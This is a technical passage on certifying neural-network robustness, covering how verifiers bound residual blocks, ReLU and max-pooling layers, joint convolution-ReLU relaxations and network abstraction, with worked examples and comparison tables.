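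The error also builds up with depth. With ten copies of x − ReLU(x) in a row, the true range stays at [−1, 0], but the interval lower bound drops by 1 per copy and reaches −11. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) warns that in real networks such as ResNet-18, the error can grow exponentially, until the numbers overflow before the last layer.

Backsubstitution keeps x as a variable, so the two paths can cancel. The lower bound is then exactly −1. The upper bound depends on the slope α of the ReLU's lower line:

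y ≤ x − αx = (1 − α)x ≤ 1 − α.

With α = 1 the upper bound is 0, which is exact. With α = 0 it is 1, no better than interval addition.

### Choosing slopes with the skip path in view

Verifiers often choose the slope of a ReLU's lower bound from the neuron's input range [l, u] alone. DeepPoly's smaller-area rule, for example, chooses slope 1 if u > −l and slope 0 otherwise, so it chooses slope 0 for x in [−1.2, 1]. If a skip connection makes the output x − ReLU(x), slope 0 gives an upper bound of 1, while slope 1 gives 0. Without the skip connection, the output is −ReLU(x) and slope 0 is better, because it gives an upper bound of 0 while slope 1 gives 1.2. The range is the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the range can choose the better slope in both.

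The table shows how the best slope changes with the rest of the block, again for x in [−1, 1].

| Output | True maximum | Bound with α = 0 | Bound with α = 1/2 | Bound with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ReLU(x) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x − ReLU(x)/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| x − ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x − 2ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For x − 2ReLU(x), neither of DeepPoly's lower slopes for ReLU (0 and 1) gives the tightest upper bound. A lower slope of α gives the upper bound (1 − 2α)x, which depends on x unless α = 1/2. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) makes the same point for networks in general: lines that minimise the area of the relaxation are optimal for one neuron but may not give the tightest bound on the network's output.

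α-CROWN solves this by treating the slopes as variables. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, compute the output bound with a full backward pass and then improve the slopes by gradient steps. The pass covers both paths of every block, so the gradient already reflects the skip connection. For x − ReLU(x) the bound is 1 − α, and the optimiser raises α until it reaches 1. For x − 2ReLU(x) the bound is |1 − 2α|, and α settles at 1/2.

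If the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best slopes give the same output bound as a linear program that uses both lower lines of every ReLU at once. Xu and colleagues can get a tighter bound than that program because they also optimise the intermediate bounds.

Intermediate bounds matter because a poor slope in one block can loosen the bounds in the next. With two consecutive blocks of the form x − ReLU(x), a lower slope of 1 in the first block gives an output range of [−1, 0], so the second ReLU is stable and needs no relaxation. A lower slope of 0 gives [−1, 1], so the second ReLU is treated as unstable. Optimising the second ReLU's lower slope later can recover some of the lost tightness, but the range fixes its upper line.

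The table also shows a drawback of settings that save memory by making many neurons share one set of slopes. If one neuron's bound contains x − ReLU(x) and another's contains −ReLU(x), no shared slope is best for both.

### The backward pass on a branching network

The procedure in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* works for any network whose layers form a graph without cycles. To bound one target neuron, the verifier does the following:

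1. Find the ranges of the hidden neurons in topological order, meaning that every layer comes after all the layers that feed it.
2. Give the target the coefficient 1 and every other neuron 0. For each layer, count how many of the layers it feeds lead to the target and still need processing.
3. Pick a layer whose count is zero and rewrite its terms using its inputs. A convolution needs a transposed convolution, a ReLU multiplies each coefficient by the slope of the appropriate line, and an addition copies the coefficients unchanged to both of its inputs.
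4. Add the new coefficients to any that those inputs already have, add any constant to a running total, and reduce each input's count by one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until only the network's input is left, then apply the closed formula for the perturbation ball.

The paper proves that the resulting bounds are sound. Backpropagation also adds up the contributions from all paths that leave a layer. The main difference is that at an unstable ReLU, the verifier chooses a line according to the sign of the coefficient.

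A verifier can get a tighter bound by adding the coefficients from both paths of a residual block before passing them back through a ReLU. In many residual networks a ReLU follows the addition, so the next block's input is h = ReLU(z). Suppose z lies in [−1, 1], the skip path gives h the coefficient 1, and the other path gives it −0.8. If the verifier adds the coefficients first, the total is 0.2h ≤ 0.2(z/2 + 1/2) ≤ 0.2, which is exact. If it passes them through the ReLU separately, it uses the upper line z/2 + 1/2 for the coefficient 1 and the lower line αz for −0.8. The bound is then (0.5 − 0.8α)z + 0.5, whose maximum over z is at least 0.5 for every α.

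The same loss occurs if a verifier first bounds each output of a block and then substitutes those bounds into later layers. Suppose a block outputs x₁ + h and x₂ + h, where h is a hidden neuron, and a later layer subtracts one from the other. h cancels if the verifier combines the coefficients before it relaxes the ReLU, but if it substitutes the output bounds, the gap between the upper and lower linear bounds on h remains in the result.

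GPUPoly also processes the ReLU layers in topological order. Müller and colleagues point out that each backward pass can then use the best available bounds for all earlier layers, whichever branch they are on.

### Lining up the windows

In a convolutional network, the two paths through a residual block arrive at the block's input with dependence sets of different sizes. Adding their coefficients neuron by neuron, as Müller and colleagues do, requires the position where each window starts. If a window starts at position a, passing back through a layer with stride s and padding p moves its start to s·a − p. Its width follows the same recurrence as in plain chains.

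A common residual block has two 3×3 convolutions with stride 1 and padding 1. Going back from a neuron at position i, the window on the convolutional path starts at i − 1 and is 3 wide after one convolution, and starts at i − 2 and is 5 wide after both. The skip path still has a single coefficient at i, which the program adds at the centre of the 5×5 window, in the neuron's own channel.

Some blocks also halve the image size by using stride 2 in the first convolution. The skip path then typically contains a 1×1 convolution with stride 2 so that the sizes match. The convolutional window starts at 2i − 3 and is 7 wide, and the skip window is the single position 2i, again at the centre of the convolutional window. If the pass enters the block with a wider window, the skip path's coefficients fall on every second position, with zeros in between.

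In both kinds of block, the skip window fits inside the convolutional window, so the dependence set grows no faster than in a plain chain with the same convolutions. However, the program has to store the skip path's coefficients until it has processed the other branch.

*CNN-Cert* writes the whole step as one formula. The block computes z = W₁∗x + b₁ and y = W₂∗ReLU(z) + b₂ + x, where ∗ is convolution. Passing W₂ and b₂ back through the ReLU gives coefficients A and a constant B, as in a plain network, so that

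y ≤ (A∗W₁ + I)∗x + A∗b₁ + B.

The kernel I has a single 1 at its centre and leaves its input unchanged. The lower bound has the same form, with the upper and lower lines of the ReLU swapped.

For a small example, take three inputs in [−1, 1] and the kernel (1, 1), so that z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂ + x₃ both lie in [−2, 2]. The second kernel is (−1/2, −1/2), and the skip path adds the middle input:

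y = x₂ − ReLU(z₁)/2 − ReLU(z₂)/2.

The lower bound uses the upper line z/2 + 1 for both neurons, so A = (−1/4, −1/4) and B = −1. Convolving A with the first kernel gives (−1/4, −1/2, −1/4), and adding I = (0, 1, 0) gives (−1/4, 1/2, −1/4). The result is

y ≥ −x₁/4 + x₂/2 − x₃/4 − 1 ≥ −2.

Interval addition gives a lower bound of −3, while the true minimum is −1. The skip path cancels half of the coefficient it would otherwise contribute, but the bound is still not exact.

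### Forward methods with shared terms

Forward methods describe each neuron once and pass that description to the next layer. They can track the dependence between two paths only if the paths' descriptions share variables.

The forward mode of auto_LiRPA stores two linear functions of the network's input that bound each neuron from above and below. At an addition, it adds the functions from both paths, so terms in the input can cancel. But it has to fix the lines for each ReLU before the signs of later coefficients are known. It therefore gives the looser bound of at least 0.5 in the example with coefficients 1 and −0.8 on the same h.

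A zonotope is a set described by a centre and a list of error terms. Mirman and colleagues use a hybrid version, in which the value of a neuron v is

v = c + a₁e₁ + … + a_m e_m + bβ.

All the error terms range over [−1, 1]. Neurons can share the terms e₁ to e_m, but β belongs to only one neuron. Without the shared terms, the expression is an ordinary interval with centre c and radius b.

In the block x − ReLU(x), the input is x = e₁. A common rule encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), which are x/2 and x/2 + 1/2 in this case. This gives

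ReLU(x) = 1/4 + e₁/2 + e₂/4,

where the new term e₂ covers the gap between the lines. The output is then

y = x − ReLU(x) = −1/4 + e₁/2 − e₂/4,

which lies in [−1, 0.5]. Half of e₁ has cancelled. If x had only an unshared term, nothing would cancel and the range would be [−2, 1] again. The zonotope also handles h − 0.8h without loss, because e₂ is shared too and both copies of the ReLU's error can cancel.

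Shared terms need memory because each one can have a coefficient for every neuron. Mirman and colleagues therefore add artificial layers that leave the network's outputs unchanged but convert unshared terms into shared ones, or the reverse. The conversion helps with a skip connection only if it happens before the two paths separate. In one set-up for ResNet-Tiny, a 12-layer network with 312,000 neurons, the analysis starts with 32 shared terms and keeps eight after the first layer, four after the first residual block, and none after the second block.

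The benefit in training was mixed. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, this set-up raised ResNet-Tiny's verified accuracy from 17.7% to 19.6% but lengthened each round of training from 130 to 220 seconds. On the 18-layer SkipNet-18, a set-up with shared terms and an extra training loss lowered verified accuracy from 20.5% to 18.5%. Mirman and colleagues found the artificial layers less necessary in larger networks with more skip connections. They suspect that such a network first learns to be provably robust along its short paths and uses the longer ones only where they barely loosen the bound.

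### The dual network

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, derive the backward pass from optimisation theory. They write the search for the smallest margin as an optimisation problem with one constraint per layer, then bound that margin using the dual problem. The dual has a set of multipliers for each layer, which play the same role as the backsubstitution coefficients, up to sign.

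A second network, the dual network, can compute the multipliers by running from the output to the input. It uses the transpose of each weight matrix and multiplies by u/(u − l) at each unstable ReLU. Skip connections remain but run in the opposite direction. At the input of each residual block, the dual network adds the multiplier from the skip path to the one from the other path, as in *CNN-Cert*'s formula.

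Linear layers and additions introduce no looseness in this method, so all the looseness comes from the ReLUs. Because the slope u/(u − l) is fixed, the range for x − ReLU(x) is [−1, 0.5], the same as with the zonotope.

During training, Wong and colleagues estimate some terms of the bound with random projections, so the computation grows linearly with the number of hidden neurons instead of quadratically. These estimates can overstate the network's robustness, so a certificate needs the exact calculation. That calculation is practical at test time because no gradients have to be stored.

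### Results on residual networks

Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP on six CIFAR-10 residual networks, using ℓ∞ perturbations and the first 1,000 test images. In the table, PGD means training on images altered by an attack. Unlike DiffAI, this training gives no guarantee.

| Network | Training | Radius | Correctly classified | Verified by CROWN-IBP | Verified by GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
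| ResNetTiny | PGD | 1/500 | 768 | 0 | 651 |
| ResNet18 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 0 | 648 |
| ResNetTiny | DiffAI | 8/255 | 371 | 203 | 244 |
| SkipNet18 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 321 | 114 | 260 |
| ResNet18 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 138 | 268 |
| ResNet34 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 126 | 229 |

GPUPoly verifies 79% of the correctly classified images on the PGD-trained ResNet18, where CROWN-IBP verifies none. On ResNet34, GPUPoly verifies 64% and CROWN-IBP 35%. The perturbation radius is about sixteen times smaller for the PGD networks than for the DiffAI networks, so the results don't show that PGD training makes a network more robust than DiffAI does.

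These results also don't show how much of GPUPoly's advantage comes from handling the skip connections well. CROWN-IBP's interval bounds lose the dependence between neurons at every convolution as well as at every addition, and it also verified no images on the plain network ConvSuper. On two plain CIFAR-10 networks trained with DiffAI for the same radius of 8/255, GPUPoly verified 1.6 and 1.7 times as many images as CROWN-IBP. On the four DiffAI residual networks, the ratio ranges from 1.2 to 2.3, but these networks have 12 to 34 layers instead of six, so depth alone could explain the higher ratios. A direct test would run GPUPoly twice on the same network, once normally and once with separate intervals for the two paths at each addition, but the paper doesn't include one.

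The running times of the two verifiers cannot be compared fairly either. The public version of CROWN-IBP did not support residual networks, so Müller and colleagues wrote their own, which is equally precise but lacks optimisations such as batching. GPUPoly's times again depend heavily on training. The median for ResNet18 is 17 milliseconds per image after DiffAI training and 397 seconds after PGD training.

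*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* used certified training on four CIFAR-10 architectures for a radius of 8/255, once with interval bounds alone and once with an added backward pass from the output. The backward pass reduced the verified error by 2.9 percentage points on a plain seven-layer network, and by 2.0 to 2.3 points on three architectures with skip connections (WideResNet, ResNeXt and DenseNet). The smaller gains on those three suggest that skip connections are not the main source of looseness in interval bounds, but the evidence is weak for networks with ordinary training because certified training adapts each network to the bound it uses.

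*CNN-Cert*'s experiments show how much a better choice of slopes can tighten the bounds. The table gives average ℓ∞ radii over ten images for small MNIST networks with two to four residual blocks.

| Residual blocks | Certified radius, parallel lines | Certified radius, adaptive lines | Gain | Average distance of attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0183 | 0.0197 | 8% | 0.0348 |
| 3 | 0.0179 | 0.0202 | 13% | 0.0423 |
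| 4 | 0.0153 | 0.0166 | 8% | 0.0676 |

On the purely convolutional networks that *CNN-Cert* tested, the same change gained 14% to 23%. The adaptive rule depends only on each neuron's range, so the earlier examples would suggest a smaller gain on residual networks, though ten images on a few small networks are too few to be sure. The attack distance is four times the certified radius with four blocks, but less than twice the radius with two. Either the bounds get looser with depth or the attacks get weaker, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

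### Where dependence is still lost

The addition in a residual block x + f(x) never requires a relaxation. A linear function L is an upper bound on x + f(x) exactly when L − x is an upper bound on f(x), so relaxing the whole block at once has no advantage over finding the best linear bound on f and then adding x. Any remaining looseness comes from how the verifier bounds f and from the intermediate bounds it uses.

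In the block with three inputs, for example, the lower bound of −2 occurs at x₁ = x₃ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Both pre-activations are 0 there, so both ReLUs return 0 and y is −1. But the upper line z/2 + 1 allows each ReLU to be as high as 1 at that point. No other choice of upper lines improves the bound, because each line has to hold over its neuron's whole range, [−2, 2].

Branch-and-bound can close this gap. Splitting both neurons gives four linear cases, and the minimum in each is −1.

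Relaxing several neurons jointly avoids the growing number of cases. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) gives a condition under which a relaxation based on sums of squares of polynomials is exact for a one-layer network. Each neuron must share inputs with at most one other neuron. Ordinary convolutional layers don't meet this condition, because neighbouring windows overlap and all channels at a position read the same window. The result therefore gives no guarantee for a typical residual block.

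For ℓ2 perturbations, bounding each ReLU separately also ignores the inputs' shared limit on total change. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie in a Euclidean ball of radius 1 around zero, and the verifier needs a lower bound on −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). Using a separate line for each ReLU gives −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1. A joint relaxation over the ball can replace the 1 with about 0.71, because x₁ and x₂ cannot both reach 1. *SDP-CROWN* uses such a relaxation and shows that it can tighten the bound by a factor of up to √n for n neurons. Adding coefficients correctly at a skip connection doesn't remove this looseness, which also occurs in plain networks.

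## Tighter relaxations for pooling windows and for convolution followed by ReLU

Backsubstitution loses tightness only at nonlinear operations, which in most convolutional networks are ReLU and max pooling. A max-pooling layer slides a small window over each channel, usually 2×2 with stride 2, and keeps the largest value in each window. A verifier can tighten its bounds by choosing better linear bounds for that maximum, and by relaxing each ReLU together with the convolution before it.

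### A linear upper bound on a maximum

Let b = max(a₁, …, a_k) be the output of a window whose inputs satisfy l_i ≤ a_i ≤ u_i. A lower bound is easy, because b ≥ a_j for every input j. For an upper bound, pick a number λ. Then

b ≤ λ + Σ ReLU(a_i − λ).

This is obvious if b is at most λ. Otherwise the largest input alone contributes b − λ, and no other term is negative. Replacing each ReLU with its usual upper line over [l_i, u_i] gives

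b ≤ λ + Σ ReLU(u_i − λ)/(u_i − l_i) · (a_i − l_i).

When every input is at its lower bound, the right-hand side equals λ, so λ must be at least l_max, the largest of the lower bounds. Any such λ gives a sound bound. If one input's lower bound exceeds all the other inputs' upper bounds, b equals that input and the verifier needs no relaxation.

Suppose a pooling window has two inputs, a₁ in [0, 4] and a₂ in [1, 3], so l_max = 1. The table compares four choices of λ at three points (a₁, a₂).

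| λ | Upper bound on b | At (0, 1), where b = 1 | At (2, 2), where b = 2 | At (4, 3), where b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75a₁ + a₂ | 1 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂ + 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.25a₁ + 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A small λ is tight when the inputs are low, and a large λ is tight when they are high.

### Which λ to use

DeepPoly uses the largest upper bound as a constant, which corresponds to λ = 4 here. *CNN-Cert* chooses λ so that the coefficients add up to 1:

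λ₀ = (Σ u_i/(u_i − l_i) − 1) / Σ 1/(u_i − l_i).

In the example, λ₀ = (1 + 1.5 − 1)/(0.25 + 0.5) = 2. If λ₀ falls outside the range from l_max to u_min, *CNN-Cert* moves it to the nearer end. Here u_min is the smallest upper bound that is at least l_max.

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) uses both λ = l_max and λ = u_min and proves that the pair is at least as tight as *CNN-Cert*'s single bound. For fixed input values, the bound is linear in λ between these two values because no term ReLU(u_i − λ) reaches zero between them. A linear function is lowest at one end of its range, so one of the two bounds is always at least as tight as *CNN-Cert*'s. In the table, λ = 1 gives the tighter bound at (0, 1), and λ = 3 does at (4, 3).

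Ostrovsky and colleagues also add a third inequality, which is the same formula with λ set to the second-largest upper bound. On a small network with two overlapping pooling windows, a linear program with the earlier relaxations gives an upper bound of 7, no better than interval arithmetic. The new inequalities lower it to 6.5. Their timing experiments combine these inequalities with a method for shrinking the network, so they don't show how much the inequalities contribute.

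A linear program can use all three inequalities at once, but backsubstitution needs a single upper bound for each window. Two later verifiers choose that bound differently. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents MaxLin, which in effect sets λ to the second-largest upper bound. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Ti-Lin, which sets λ to the third-largest upper bound, or to l_max if that is larger. For a 2×2 window, adding Ti-Lin's bound to the three from Ostrovsky and colleagues would make a linear program as tight as the λ formula allows, since the best λ at any point is either l_max or one of the upper bounds.

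### Certified radii with different pooling bounds

The MaxLin paper compares three of these choices inside the same verifier. The table gives certified ℓ∞ radii, averaged over ten images per network.

| Network | *CNN-Cert* | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.0132 | 0.0184 | 0.0208 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.0129 | 0.0182 | 0.0271 |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 0.0085 | 0.0122 | 0.0167 |
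| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.00115 | 0.00146 | 0.00169 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 0.00056 | 0.00070 | 0.00085 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 |

MaxLin and *CNN-Cert* differ only in their pooling bounds, and their running times are similar. On the five-layer MNIST network, replacing *CNN-Cert*'s pooling bounds with MaxLin's more than doubles the certified radius.

MaxLin and Ti-Lin use the same lower bound, the input whose range has the highest midpoint, so they differ only in λ. Both papers evaluate an upper bound by the volume between it and the function it encloses. This volume depends only on the bound's value at the centre of the input box, which for both methods is the average of the two largest input upper bounds. The volumes are therefore equal and can't explain why MaxLin performs better.

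The size of the coefficients is a more likely explanation. Backsubstitution replaces each a_i with its own upper bound, and any slack in that bound is multiplied by the coefficient of a_i. A larger λ means smaller coefficients, so MaxLin picks up less of the slack from the ReLUs before the pooling layer.

The advantage can reverse when there is no such slack. Xiao and colleagues argue that Ti-Lin is more precise once branch-and-bound has made the preceding ReLUs exact, and report certified accuracy up to 28.6 percentage points above MaxLin's. It therefore makes sense to try MaxLin's choice first with plain backsubstitution, and Ti-Lin's first when splitting ReLUs.

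These formulas use only the ranges of the inputs, so they work for any maximum of a few numbers. They ignore the fact that neighbouring inputs in a pooling window usually come from overlapping convolution windows. For example, let a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₂ + x₃, with every x in [−1, 1]. A verifier can write the maximum as

max(a₁, a₂) = a₂ + ReLU(a₁ − a₂).

The ranges of a₁ and a₂ alone place the difference in [−4, 4], and the usual ReLU line then gives (a₁ + a₂)/2 + 2, which is *CNN-Cert*'s bound. But x₂ cancels in the difference, so backsubstitution finds the narrower range [−2, 2] and lowers the bound to (a₁ + a₂)/2 + 1, a gain that does come from the architecture.

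Rewriting a 2×2 pooling window with ReLUs requires nesting them, and their relaxation errors add up. Ti-Lin certified up to 65 percentage points more images than OSIP, a verifier that turns pooling into linear layers and ReLUs, and ran up to 421 times faster.

### Why pooling costs so much radius

If all the inputs of a window have the same range [l, u], every linear upper bound on their maximum is at least u at the centre of the box. This is because the maximum is u both at the corner where the first input is u and the rest are l, and at the opposite corner, and the centre lies halfway between them. No linear bound is therefore tighter at the centre than the constant u, which exceeds the true maximum there, (l + u)/2, by half the width of the input range. For an unstable ReLU with a symmetric range, the gap at the centre is only a quarter of the width.

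The relaxation of pooling is also rarely exact, because a window becomes linear only when one input's range lies above all the others. Neighbouring positions in an image tend to have similar values, so their ranges can overlap even for small perturbations.

Even the better bounds can leave many robust images uncertified. On one MNIST network, Ti-Lin certified 4.2% of images, when the upper limit for any verifier was 71.9%. The gap was smaller on a seven-layer MNIST network, where Ti-Lin certified 90.1% and the limit was 100%.

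A designer can avoid this relaxation by replacing max pooling with average pooling or a strided convolution. Average pooling over a 2×2 window is a convolution with stride 2 and four weights of 1/4, so backsubstitution handles it exactly. A strided convolution is also linear, and any ReLU after it needs only the ordinary relaxation. The designer has to choose before training because neither computes the same function as max pooling, so replacing the pooling layers in a trained network would mean certifying a different network.

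### Relaxing a convolution and its ReLU together

The usual ReLU relaxation uses only the range of the pre-activation z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) also uses the range of every input to the neuron. An earlier mixed-integer formulation by Anderson and colleagues describes the same region, but it needs an extra variable for each neuron and doesn't fit easily into backsubstitution.

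Let h = ReLU(z) with z = w·x + b and each x_i in [L_i, U_i]. Write t_i for the position of x_i within its range, from 0 at the end where w_i x_i is smallest to 1 at the end where it is largest. Moving input i across its whole range raises z by d_i = |w_i|(U_i − L_i), so

z = l + Σ d_i t_i,

where l is the lowest value of z over the box and u = l + Σ d_i is the highest. Suppose l < 0 < u. Now choose coefficients c_i between 0 and d_i that add up to u. Each such choice gives a sound bound:

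h ≤ Σ c_i t_i.

The right-hand side is never negative, so the inequality holds when h = 0. The right-hand side is also at least z, because z − Σ c_i t_i = l + Σ (d_i − c_i)t_i ≤ l + Σ (d_i − c_i) = 0.

The usual upper line over [l, u] sets each c_i to the same fraction of d_i, c_i = d_i·u/(u − l). The new inequalities come from the extreme choices, which set c_i to d_i for some inputs, to whatever remains for one input, and to zero for the rest. Together with h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the input ranges, they describe the tightest possible convex relaxation of one neuron over a box of inputs.

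In the earlier example with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and both inputs in [−1, 1], backsubstitution gave h₁ + h₂ ≤ 3 instead of the true maximum, 2. For h₁, we have d₁ = d₂ = u = 2. Putting all of u on x₂ gives h₁ ≤ x₂ + 1. The same choice for h₂ gives h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two bounds gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which is exact.

If backsubstitution has already given a narrower range for z than the input box implies, the usual line over that range can still be tighter at some points, so both bounds are worth keeping.

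### Finding the right inequality quickly

Each inequality corresponds to a choice of which inputs receive their full d_i, so the number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show that a neuron with n inputs can need up to ⌈n/2⌉ · C(n, ⌈n/2⌉) inequalities, which is 2 for two inputs, 630 for a 3×3 kernel on one channel, and about 281 million for a 3×3 kernel on three channels.

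At a point where the current relaxation is too loose, a verifier can find the inequality that gives the lowest bound without listing them all. It can sort the inputs by t_i and allocate the total u starting with the smallest t_i, giving each input its full d_i until u runs out. Sorting takes on the order of n log n operations, and a more careful version of the procedure takes linear time. For example, at x = (1, 0), h₁ has t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 0.5, so the whole amount goes to x₂. This gives h₁ ≤ 1, where the usual line gives h₁ ≤ 1.5.

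A convolution's small fan-in reduces the computation this search needs. A neuron with a 3×3 kernel over 64 channels has 576 inputs, compared with 65,536 if it were densely connected to a 32×32 layer with 64 channels. The inequality also involves only inputs in the neuron's window, so the dependence sets in backsubstitution don't grow any faster. But its coefficients differ from neuron to neuron, so a program can no longer use one shared kernel for that step.

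The new bound may also help less for a neuron with a narrow window, because the gap between it and the usual upper line can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

### Results on the ERAN networks

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers from these inequalities:

- FastC2V starts with a DeepPoly backward pass, then runs forward to find the neuron values at which the bound is reached. At each neuron it looks for the most violated inequality, substitutes it for the upper line and repeats the backward pass.
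- OptC2V solves a linear program and adds the most violated inequalities in three rounds.

They tested both on networks from the public ERAN collection, using the first 1,000 test images and excluding those the network misclassified. In the table, LP is a linear program with the usual relaxation of every ReLU, and kPoly is a verifier that relaxes several neurons jointly. The last row counts the images on which an attack failed, so no verifier can verify more images than that.

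| Method | MNIST ConvSmall, ε = 0.12 | MNIST ConvBig, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 162 | 652 | 359 |
| FastC2V | 274 | 691 | 390 |
| LP | 242 | 743 | 373 |
| OptC2V | 436 | 771 | 398 |
| kPoly | 347 | 736 | 399 |
| No attack found | 746 | 831 | 482 |

FastC2V beat the linear program on both ConvSmall networks despite being faster, taking 5 and 15 seconds per image compared with 23 and 38. OptC2V took between 55 and 105 seconds.

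Dense networks gain as much as convolutional ones. FastC2V verified 48% to 74% more images than DeepPoly on four dense MNIST networks and 69% more on the convolutional MNIST ConvSmall network, none of which had been trained for robustness. It verified only 6% and 9% more on the other two convolutional networks, which had been trained for robustness, so training seems to matter more here than convolution.

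### Constraints over several neurons

Even the tightest relaxation of each neuron can miss how neurons depend on each other. Suppose the output in the earlier example is y = h₁ + h₂ − x₁. Its true maximum is 1, but both the usual relaxation and the stronger inequalities allow 2. The constraint

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1

holds throughout the box and gives y ≤ 1 at once. A verifier can find it only by considering the two neurons together. In a convolutional layer, h₁ and h₂ could be two channels at the same position, with kernels (1, 1) and (1, −1).

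kPoly adds such constraints for groups of ReLUs in the same layer. PRIMA extends the idea to other operations, including max pooling, and MN-BaB combines PRIMA's constraints with branch-and-bound. Xiao and colleagues point out in the MaxLin paper that the number of constraints can grow exponentially, which makes large networks impractical.

Better pooling bounds can bring larger gains with less computation. *CAPM* (Bai et al., 2025) extends the dual-network method to max pooling. In favourable cases, its verifier reached 98%, compared with 76% for PRIMA and 73% for DeepPoly, and ran 40 times faster than PRIMA.

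Convolutional structure can help in choosing which neurons to constrain jointly. In the first layer under an ℓ∞ perturbation, two neurons that read separate sets of pixels vary independently, so a joint constraint adds nothing to the tightest separate ones. Neurons with overlapping windows are better candidates, especially different channels at the same position, which read the same inputs. In deeper layers, neurons with separate windows can still depend on the same pixels through earlier layers, so overlap is a less reliable guide.

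In some unusual convolutions, each neuron shares inputs with so few others that the condition for exactness in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* is met. If the stride equals the filter size, the windows don't overlap, and with only two output channels each neuron shares inputs with exactly one other. The relaxation then splits into blocks of two neurons.

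### Sparse second-order cone relaxations

*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) captures some of the same dependence through products of neuron values. A full semidefinite program has a variable for the product of every pair of neurons, but this method keeps at most 32 products per hidden layer: 16 between a neuron and one of its inputs, 8 between neurons in the same layer, and 8 between neurons in the previous layer.

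For each selected product p of two values v and v′, four linear inequalities bound p using the ranges of v and v′. Another constraint, p² ≤ s·s′, links p to variables s and s′, which represent the squares of v and v′. This is a second-order cone constraint, which a solver handles much faster than a condition on one large matrix. The relaxation also uses the identity h² = hz, which holds for every ReLU because its output h is either 0 or its input z. Expanding z gives h² as a weighted sum of products of h with the neuron's inputs, plus a bias term. The method uses an interval to bound any products it leaves out.

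| Network | Radius | Linear baseline | Second-order cone relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.010 | 0% | 86.67% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.001 | 2.00% | 41.02% |
| MNIST, dense with one hidden layer | 0.1 | 12.31% | 52.31% |

On the dense network, a full semidefinite program certified 86.15% of test images but took 329 minutes per image, compared with 0.31 minutes for the cone relaxation.

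The 32 products may account for only part of the jump from 0% to 86.67%. The linear baseline follows Wong and Kolter's relaxation and ran in PyTorch, while the cone relaxation ran in an optimisation solver. If the baseline used Wong and Kolter's fast dual bound with fixed slopes, part of the gain comes from solving the linear part exactly.

The gains over α,β-CROWN are much smaller. On convolutional networks trained for certified robustness, the two methods usually differ by less than two percentage points, mostly in favour of the cone relaxation. α,β-CROWN had a limit of 120 seconds per property and a GPU with 12 gigabytes of memory, and it ran out of memory in two of the MNIST tests. On CIFAR-10, the cone relaxation took about 305 seconds per image and α,β-CROWN took about 120.

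The method makes little use of convolutional sparsity. Maleki and colleagues treat a convolution as an ordinary linear map and rank pairs by the neurons' ranges and their estimated influence on the output. The product of a neuron and an input outside its window scores zero because the weight between them is zero, but two neurons in the same layer can be paired even if their windows don't overlap.

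A selection rule designed for convolutions could instead keep all the products for a few complete windows. With a 3×3 kernel on one channel, nine products would cover every input in the identity for h², so that neuron would need no interval for omitted products. With 64 channels, the identity has 576 products, far above the current limit of 16 per layer.

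## Shrinking the problem with the receptive field

Tighter relaxations require more computation for each bound, so it helps to have fewer neurons to bound. Because a convolutional neuron depends on only a small window of its input, a verifier can sometimes leave out part of the network, or prove that a local change to the image cannot affect most of the network. How much this helps depends mainly on how many pixels may change.

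### Removing neurons and restoring them when needed

The CNN-Abs framework of Ostrovsky and colleagues works with an existing exact solver. To leave the solver fewer undecided ReLUs to split, CNN-Abs starts with a much smaller network:

1. It computes a range for every neuron with any sound method.
2. It finds the deepest convolutional or pooling layer that has no dense layer before it, and cuts the incoming connections of all the neurons there. Each of them becomes a free input that can take any value in its range.
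3. It deletes every hidden neuron that no longer has a path to the output, which at first leaves only the last few layers.
4. The solver searches this smaller network for a forbidden output.

If the solver finds none, the original network has none either. In the original, the values of the cut neurons always lie within their ranges, so the smaller network can produce every output that the original can. It can also produce others, because the cut neurons no longer depend on the image or on each other.

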